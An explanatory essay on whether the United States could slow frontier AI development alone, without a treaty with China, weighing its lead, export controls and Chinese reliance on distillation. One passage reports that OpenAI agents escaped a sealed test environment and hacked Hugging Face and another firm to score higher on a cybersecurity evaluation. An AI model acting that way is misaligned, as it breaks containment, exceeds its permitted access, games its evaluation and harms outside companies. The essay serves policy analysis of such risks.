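# Can One Country Govern Advanced AI Alone? Unilateral National Action as an Alternative to a Superintelligence Treaty

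## What it means for one country to govern AI alone

Unilateral governance of AI means rules, limits or pressure that one state imposes without waiting for other states to agree. The usual alternative is a treaty, above all one between the United States and China. Many states already regulate the AI that people use within their borders, but steering or slowing the world's most advanced AI systems is much harder for a single state. Only the United States is a serious candidate, because American companies build nearly all of them.

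Frontier AI means the most capable models in existence at a given time, including those that companies use only in-house. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make most of them. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI are some months behind, and they often publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download and run the models. Every developer needs compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

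Superintelligence, a further stage that nobody has reached, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The word can mislead readers of official US documents because, since September 2026, the US government has also used it as its name for AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's dialogue with Beijing on "super intelligence", described in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), is about AI in general.

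Most people who want to slow frontier AI fear that its makers will lose control of it. They worry most about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. The full form of this is called recursive self-improvement. If each generation of models helps to build the next one faster, the methods for testing and controlling them may fall behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this process has already begun, and that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026. He had thought little of the calls for a pause in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak models of the time. He argued that researchers now have models worth studying, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead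 at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026).

Amodei wants pacing, which means deliberately slowing improvement in frontier capabilities without necessarily stopping it. A pause is the extreme case of pacing, so the two are easy to confuse, and opponents of pacing often argue against a pause instead.

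### Restraint, denial and dominance

"America should act alone" can mean at least three different policies. Under restraint, a country limits its own firms, for instance by capping the compute they may use to build new models. Under denial, it keeps foreigners from getting the chips, machinery or models they would need to develop advanced AI. Under dominance, it races ahead so that it can set terms for everyone else.

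These policies require different assets. The Netherlands could carry out a good deal of denial, since a Dutch company makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, but it has no leading AI developer to restrain. China could restrain its own developers, but that would not slow the leading developers elsewhere. The United States has the means to try all three policies.

Restraint, dominance and denial can also conflict. Restraint uses up a country's lead, while dominance preserves it. Denial can serve either purpose, because a government can use the months it gains by withholding chips for safety work or for getting further ahead. In a paper on two scenarios for the US and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their present task is largely to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. This argument treats denial as a means to dominance,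 though Anthropic's chief executive now asks for restraint as well. The two positions can be consistent, since a country may hold its rivals back so that it has time to slow down. But evidence for one policy is not evidence for another. Proof that chip rules hurt Chinese developers would not show whether Washington would use the time gained for safety work.

Export controls are a hard case for this definition. Suppose the United States decides alone to bar sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips. The United States claims legal authority over many foreign goods made with American technology, which gives it leverage over both firms. But if the Dutch and Taiwanese governments refused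 to cooperate, China could still get much of what the rule bars, so the effect of this unilateral decision depends on other countries. The rule can reasonably be called unilateral as long as the United States adopts it without a prior agreement and would keep it over its allies' objections. Once the allies adopt matching rules as part of a bargain, the policy belongs to a coalition, and its success no longer shows what one country can do by itself.

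If the United States pauses AI development and announces that it will resume unless China follows within six months, the pause is still unilateral, because America moves first without waiting for anyone. An offer to pause when China does is not unilateral, because nothing happens until China agrees. A conditional policy is therefore unilateral if the condition determines when it ends rather than when it starts. The distinction matters because the most detailed American proposals for restraint include this kind of exit.

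The third case has already happened. In 2026 Washington applied export controls, a tool of denial, to models from an American company. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline entirely for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the result a "secret, de facto licensing system" and notes that it exempts Chinese open-weight models. A tool of denial thus became a limited form of restraint, since the government held back releases but companies could still improve their models in-house. Washington has shown that it will restrict its own firms without asking Beijing first, but not yet that it will slow their development of AI.

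### How the question came up in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a sealed test environment onto the internet and broken into at least two other companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a leading advocate of speed, but he conceded that the industry might have to pace development so that society could strengthen its defences against the new capabilities.

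A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It soon had more than 1,100 signers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, which they wrote the world lacks today. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

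The signers wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarized this as the much stronger claim that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Competitive pressure puts whoever slows down at a disadvantage, but whether it makes slowing down useless depends on what the competitors are able to do.

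The short essay *America First* starts from two claims common in the AI industry, sometimes made by the same people. The first is that America cannot slow down without a global deal because China would overtake it, and the second is that Chinese models progress by borrowing from American ones. If the second claim is right, the first looks doubtful, since a country that depends on American work could not simply overtake America when it slows. Slowing the progress of American models might then slow everyone, with "no treaty required". The essay acknowledges that its evidence is largely social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate, and it calls its own reasoning speculation. It ends by asking for a measurement of how much of any new foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones.

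The essay suggests that American companies could slow the release of new capabilities while their internal progress continued at about the same speed, which would leave imitators less to copy and preserve the American lead. But the signers of the July letter fear what happens inside the companies, where automated research takes place and where OpenAI's agents got loose. A slower release schedule would hold back Moonshot but do little about that danger, and better data would not change this. To address the fear that prompted it, unilateral restraint has to cover internal models as well.

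In early August the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, published *How to pace the US frontier*, the fullest case for restraint by one country. The group would prefer an international agreement, but argued that it may be good for the United States to start alone. China might then do the same out of concern for its own safety. If it did not, conditions might change later, and the United States would by then know how to run such a regime. Even if China never restrained its own development, the American lead would still leave room to slow down for a while and then speed up again.

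Amodei's essay of 12 September made this front-page news. He proposed three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately adopted this step on its own, and Amodei called on governments to make its competitors do the same. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate as far as that is possible. Nolan reported that Amodei would begin this third step with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. White noted in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced support.

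This plan has no separate step for a national government acting alone, but such a government could carry out much of the first two steps. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Since nearly all the frontier companies in the democratic world are American, one American law could bind most of them without another country's agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his follow-up in November, moved in that direction by setting out principles for AI legislation.

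### The argument in six premises

Put together from these texts and from what they take for granted, the argument for acting alone runs as follows.

1. *The frontier is American.* There are two ways to measure the lead. The capability gap is how many months ago the leader had the performance that the follower has now. The catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. The AI Futures Project puts the gap at four to eight months, but the catch-up time at about a year if American progress halted.
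2. *Followers depend on it.* The second figure is larger because Chinese developers use algorithms discovered in America and practise distillation: they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that some of the stronger model's abilities carry over. When the leader slows, there is less to copy.
3. *Chip controls close the independent route.* A developer with nothing to copy could still make its own way forward, given enough compute. Export controls, national rules that forbid or license the sale of goods, software or services to foreign buyers, are the main obstacle. Their weakness is leakage, the movement of restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply.
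4. *Washington can bind its firms.* The government needs the legal power to limit frontier development, and inspectors able to tell whether companies comply.
5. *It can keep to the policy while others either match it or cannot exploit it.* Here the United States needs a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others believe because breaking it would be costly or difficult. It may hope for reciprocity: a matching step by another state in answer to a first step taken without any agreement.
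6. *Voters will back it.* Majorities in polls are not enough. What counts is salience, how much an issue weighs with voters when they decide, as distinct from what they answer when asked about it. A warning shot, meaning an AI incident serious enough to change minds but not so serious that it is too late to act, might raise it.

The "either … or" in the fifth premise makes the argument more resilient than it first seems. The plan can still largely work if China refuses to slow down but depends on American models and chips, or if China could advance alone but chooses to match the American step. It fails if China is both unwilling to slow down and able to continue alone. The argument therefore relies heavily on the premise that China is dependent, for which *America First* could offer little hard evidence.

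How strong the premises must be depends on the conclusion they are meant to support. The modest conclusion is that acting alone is a useful first step. This requires Washington to be able to bind its firms and keep enough public support to do so, but America's lead need not last long. The country would gain inspectors and rules that it could later extend to others, and it would show Beijing that it is serious. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible for this reason, and then to try very hard for an international deal.

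A bolder conclusion is that acting alone works as a stopgap, gaining a limited amount of time whatever China does. It then matters a great deal how long China would take to catch up and how that time could be extended. The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic regime could gain "at most a year or so" if China does not join in. It illustrates the possible benefit with numbers that are invented but meant seriously: a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development continues at full speed, and around 40% under strict domestic rules that still keep the United States ahead of China. If those figures were roughly right, the stopgap would be well worth having but would still leave the world in terrible danger.

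The strongest conclusion is that unilateral action can fully replace a treaty. This would require all six premises to hold for as long as the danger lasts, including that Chinese developers stay dependent even though they have every reason not to. Few people defend this conclusion outright. *America First* only asks whether unilateral action might be "nearly as effective" as global action, and much faster. Lifland suspects that Amodei leans toward the stronger conclusion, because the November essay seems to promise very small risks but hardly mentions other countries, though he admits that Amodei never says so explicitly. Lifland himself thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

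### "The Chinese won't pause"

Bessent raised the standard objection on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay. "We can't pause," he said at a public event. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Sedensky reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) that President Trump has also resisted calls for a slowdown, arguing that it would help China catch up.

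Bessent had a point about Chinese intentions. When Amodei's essay appeared, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering, and White reported that China has no plans to slow its AI development. The head of China's Ministry of State Security did warn around the same time that AI could threaten the Communist Party, but nobody in Beijing had offered to stop developing it.

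Bessent's argument that America cannot pause because China will not holds only if a Chinese developer would then gain something that matters more than the safety America had gained. A supporter of acting alone can accept that China will keep going but argue that, with less to copy and too few chips, it will not get far before the United States has used the time. The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026) reports that only five months earlier Bessent himself had dismissed the suggestion that China was catching up fast, although he put the American lead at just three to six months. With a lead that short, a long pause is reckless, but his objection does not rule out a slower pace or a pause of a few months without further argument.

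A country that races to superhuman AI with weak security may soon have it stolen by its rival. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from being able to keep a determined state from stealing their models. Slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave the country with a larger lead when the lead matters most. This reply to Bessent doesn't rely on Chinese goodwill, but it does assume that security would improve during the slowdown, which no law on pacing guarantees.

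The administration has since softened its tone, but not its position on the speed of AI development. On 16 September Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to Curi and Caputo's *Scoop: U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026). By 20 September he had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The dialogue he described in November covers testing advanced models and communicating about serious incidents, but ChinaTechNews found no commitment in it to slow AI development.

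## How far ahead the United States is

When people say that the United States is "six months ahead", they usually mean the capability gap, a backward-looking measure that anyone can check because both models exist. A government considering a pause needs the catch-up time, which is a forecast.

The capability gap and the catch-up time are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did over the same range. If the follower is D points behind on some scale of ability, the leader gained a points a year, and the follower gains b, then the capability gap is D/a years and the catch-up time is D/b. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), estimates that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was about 5.5 points below Anthropic's Mythos Preview in July 2026. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, so the capability gap was under three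 months and the catch-up time almost five.

### Turning scores into months

The scale in that example comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores for spring 2026 show how suddenly the gap can change. On 19 April the best Chinese model on the index was GLM-5.1, with 149.94 points, just short of the 150.00 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.60. That beat GPT-5 but not the next American model to raise the top score, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.45. Measured from the release of the earliest American model that still outscored China's best, the gap fell overnight from over eight months to five, although the best Chinese score had risen by less than two points.

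The gap grows by a day for every day without a new Chinese model. To smooth out these fluctuations, Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal when it compares the two countries. GLM-5.1 then ties with GPT-5, and the gap on 19 April was already five months. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

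Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for January to May 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries. Open models were an average of four months behind if catching up meant a score statistically hard to distinguish from an older closed model's, and six months behind if it meant a higher score. The average gap in scores was eight points, which equals nearly seven months of progress at the rate Epoch AI finds for the frontier since late 2024, about 14 points a year. Much the same scores therefore give a gap of four, six or nearly seven months, depending on the method.

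### Tests that developers cannot see

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It combined the results into a single score using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

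On the resulting scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier.

DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On abstract puzzles from a non-public set, the scores were 46% and 63%. Developers can tune a model to tests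 they can see, even without meaning to, so the private results deserve more trust. CAISI had also committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that favored American models. However, it gave all five fields equal weight, so the single cybersecurity test and the single set of puzzles, where DeepSeek V4 was weak, strongly affected the total.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measured the gap in cybersecurity alone. It tested models on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched the best American models from four months earlier. In the long attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the gap at four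 to seven months, down from six to ten for models from early and mid-2025. It considers the long attack weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. But automated AI research also consists of long tasks, so the larger figure is probably more relevant to a race.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

All these measurements predate Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) announced that the "commanding lead" was gone, based on rankings by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, he wrote that a lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". The widely used index of the testing firm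 Artificial Analysis gave his claim some support, ranking only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol above K3. But Moonshot itself wrote that K3's overall performance still trailed those two models.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was a very good model but at least four months behind, with six as his median guess. He expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and noted that its preliminary Epoch score fell exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, estimated a gap of three to five months. The estimates differ mainly in the evidence they use.

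| Who | Basis | K3's capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | Benchmarks and rankings at release | Weeks |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Interconnects | Release materials | 3 to 5 months |
| scaling01 | Epoch index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Epoch index, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Mowshowitz | Overall judgement | At least 4 months, median 6 |

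The blogger's two indices give results that differ by a factor of more than three. Agentic work and short programming problems, where K3 is strongest, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The Epoch index also includes harder problems, such as FrontierMath's mathematics problems, on which K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included no cybersecurity tests and little mathematics.

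A week after the release, the two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest American models took full control of the program in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. In the simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

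These results are hard to reconcile with a gap of weeks, but they cover only one field and the institutes did not convert them into months. K3 may also be unusually weak at hacking. Mowshowitz relays a hypothesis that Moonshot trained it partly on the outputs of Fable 5, which refuses such tasks. Fedasiuk's claim holds up fairly well for everyday programming, but for the hardest work an estimate of four to six months looks much more accurate.

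Some of the smallest published gaps are given as percentages rather than months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) gives the report's figure for March as 2.7%. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These percentages are a poor measure of how many months China is behind, because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 by only six points on GPQA-Diamond, but CAISI found an overall gap of eight months.

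### Models that nobody outside has tested

These figures all date models by their public release or announcement. But in a race to automate AI research, the best model inside the company matters most, as one participant argued in the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but they probably hold them back for less time. The same blogger thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing could add a month to the true gap.

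The US government's interventions in 2026 distorted the figures further. When it delayed the general release of GPT-5.6, an older model remained OpenAI's best public model for longer, which made Chinese models look closer to American ones than they were. Any policy that slowed releases but not internal development would have the same effect, shrinking the measured gap while the real gap stayed the same or grew. Politicians who judge such a policy by public rankings could wrongly conclude that it was eroding the US lead.

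Private tests and unreleased models both suggest that the usual estimates of the US lead are too low. UK AISI's tests may overstate the lead by a smaller amount, because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underrated them.

Figures from autumn 2026 have not settled how far ahead the United States is. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* took its estimate from a Mozilla report. In October, Park (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격*, reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the American leader. A DeepSeek model was second in the firm's cybersecurity ranking, which is a surprise after K3's poor showing in July and suggests that Chinese developers may be closing the gap in cybersecurity. Yet in late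 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Ahmed's figure is a forecast, and the October rankings have the same weaknesses as those of July. Testing K3.1 Pro on private tasks would provide better evidence than either.

### Whether a month is worth more than it used to be

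Mowshowitz conceded that the gap was shorter than before but added that "the months are denser now". There is good evidence that each month now brings more progress. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR on much of this.

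Later that month METR reported that the length of tasks models can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans, was doubling about every 3.6 months. UK AISI has seen a similar acceleration in cybersecurity. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of eight months in a November 2025 estimate and 4.7 months in a February 2026 estimate, and reports that two later models beat both trends. A leader six months ahead can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as the follower can if task length doubles every eight months, and more than three times as long if it doubles every 3.6 months.

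This makes a month of lead more valuable to a country that wants to stay ahead, but the benefit to a country that wants to pause is less clear. A six-month lead still gives it at most six months for safety work, although AI may speed up that work too. Pausing automated research also means giving up the speedup that made each month of lead more valuable. Meanwhile, the follower gets closer to models that could speed up its own research, and if it has the compute to use them, it may close the remaining gap faster than its past record suggests. METR studied one American company, so its findings cannot show whether Moonshot or DeepSeek has begun to speed up in the same way.

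### How long a pause the lead allows

The first premise, that the frontier is American, is true. Evidence from 2026 supports a capability gap of roughly four to eight months between released models. The gap is smaller in everyday programming and probably larger between the companies' unreleased models. The catch-up time is less certain. The blogger Scaling01 projects from trend lines that a Chinese model will reach the level of Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and early March 2027. Scaling01 counts this as 8.6 to 11 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, but it is only about five to eight months from the release of Kimi K3.

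On those trend lines, if the United States had paused in July and wanted to keep a two-month lead, it would have had to resume after three to six months. But the trend lines cover years in which Chinese developers could always learn from continuing American advances. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the American frontier stopped advancing, which would allow a pause of about ten months. Which estimate is more accurate depends on how much of China's progress comes from learning from American advances.

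## Whether rivals would slow down if the United States did

The capability gap between American and Chinese models reflects continued work by American developers. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would look like if American developers slowed down. They divide the abilities of Chinese models into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and those that come from the United States. Some American inputs, such as smuggled chips, would keep working during a pause. A pause would mainly cut the supply of new knowledge, which reaches China through distillation, the copying of ideas, and theft.

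### Three ways to learn from the leader

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, it first imitates good solutions to problems, then attempts hard problems itself and is rewarded for each success, a step called reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways a stronger model can help train a weaker one. It can write training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, clean errors out of training data, and grade the weaker model's attempts. Grading complex work, such as the translation of a whole codebase into another programming language, takes a very capable model.

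Competitors can also pick up ideas without access to a model. Researchers publish, gossip and change jobs, and competitors who learn only that something works still know where to put their effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies followed within months, sometimes using several times less compute.

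Theft can involve a model's weights or unpublished algorithms. Stolen weights give a rival all of the model's abilities at once, so a single theft could eliminate a lead. Distillation only gradually reduces a lead, since it transfers some of the model's abilities and requires a new training run.

### Evidence that China depends on American models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest model outputs. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the exchanges with Claude came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models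 process. The imitation step in training DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens.

CNAS also cites the companies' behaviour as evidence that distillation is useful. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. CNAS argues that firms in such a cutthroat market would be unlikely to go to this trouble for no benefit. That is a fair inference, but distillation could be worthwhile simply because it is cheaper than the alternatives, so Chinese progress would not necessarily stop without it.

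The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company depends on them. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, another think tank's study, breaks Anthropic's figures down by company: over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and only 150,000 for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they yielded between one and four billion tokens, less than R1's imitation data. Z.AI, whose model was the top Chinese one on Epoch AI's index until 20 April, was not among the three. But these figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic detected, and it has since linked Z.AI and Alibaba to others.

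Chinese research papers provide a different kind of evidence. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of them for the Jamestown Foundation. In one, a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences used trick prompts to make models reveal their origins. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This suggests distillation but does not show how much, since a model can also pick up such phrases from chatbot transcripts on the internet. Many of the other papers are by military researchers working with small models, and they describe experiments on American models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models in the summary but writes in the conclusion that its role "is not decisive", which fits the papers better.

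More direct evidence came in autumn 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic got better at blocking distillation. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date partly because of these safeguards, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost distillation completely. These researchers know far better than any outsider how much distillation helps them, but their estimate is public only second-hand.

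By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had fallen to twelfth place on the Artificial Analysis index, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a commentary by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, links the widening gap to American efforts to stop AI abilities from spreading. But the index had switched to harder and less public tests in late October, and the same model had ranked fourth under the old ones. The drop therefore reflects the change in tests more than any sudden loss of access.

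### Evidence that China could manage alone

Reinforcement learning is the main technical reason to doubt that Chinese developers depend heavily on American models. It trains a model on its own attempts rather than another model's answers, and much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from it. A model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, and examples distilled from a stronger model help it reach that point. But DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate, and this worked, though less efficiently. A Chinese developer without access to Claude would therefore lose a convenient starting point for reinforcement learning but could still use the method.

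The argument is strongest for mathematics and short programs, which a computer can check automatically. Long, open-ended tasks need a grader, and a strong American model is useful for this. Developers also need large numbers of realistic practice tasks, some of which Chinese companies buy from American suppliers. Reinforcement learning therefore reduces China's dependence on answers from American models but does not end its reliance on American help.

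American companies get much of their training data by paying experts in science, medicine or law to solve problems and write down their reasoning. CNAS observes that China's industry for such data is underdeveloped, and takes this as a sign that Chinese developers rely on distillation instead. But China has plenty of experts, and its companies may have hired relatively few of them because querying Claude was cheaper. In that case, the industry would grow once distillation became difficult, and Chinese developers could replace distillation by spending more money and time.

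Chinese labs also do a good deal of original research. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told a House committee that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" China's progress. Chan cited DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which cuts the computation and memory a model needs for long texts and which Z.AI has adopted. Chan also cited a Moonshot design that handles up to a million tokens at much lower cost. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that Americans build on Chinese models too. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and admitted this only after developers spotted the name in the software.

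Nobody in the dispute over distillation is neutral. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has used the accusations to argue for export controls. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American charges groundless and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Properly measuring how much distilled data improves a Chinese model would settle much of the dispute, but no such measurement exists. According to CNAS, it would require training the same model twice, with and without that data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

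### What a developer with a tenth of the compute can do

Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI (then Zhipu AI) combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up. For each, it asks whether the method helps the poorer company more than the richer one, because a method that helps both equally leaves the tenfold difference in place.

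Epoch AI doubts that a poorer company could gain much of an advantage by inventing better methods faster or by copying the leader's innovations. Scarcity encourages efficiency, but testing new ideas also takes compute, and richer companies pay better. OpenAI and Google produced most of the big advances, including reasoning models. Copying saves research costs, but a new training run may take three months, during which the leader makes further progress. Richer companies can also use methods that poorer ones publish.

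The evidence is better for the third route, distillation. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows how they compared with R1 on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
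| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI calculates that reaching these scores without distillation would have taken several times more pre-training compute for GPQA and at least hundreds of times more for MATH. Such a large difference between the two tests is suspicious, and distilled models often do worse on tasks outside the standard benchmarks. As broader evidence, Epoch AI cites the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Its overall guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation makes a company's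 compute go several times further. That would close much, but not all, of a tenfold gap in compute.

None of the distilled models in the table matches its teacher on any test. Epoch AI likewise says that, of the three routes, only independent innovation can take a follower past the frontier, while copying and distillation mainly help it catch up. If China depends on distillation, it could therefore follow closely for years and still struggle to lead.

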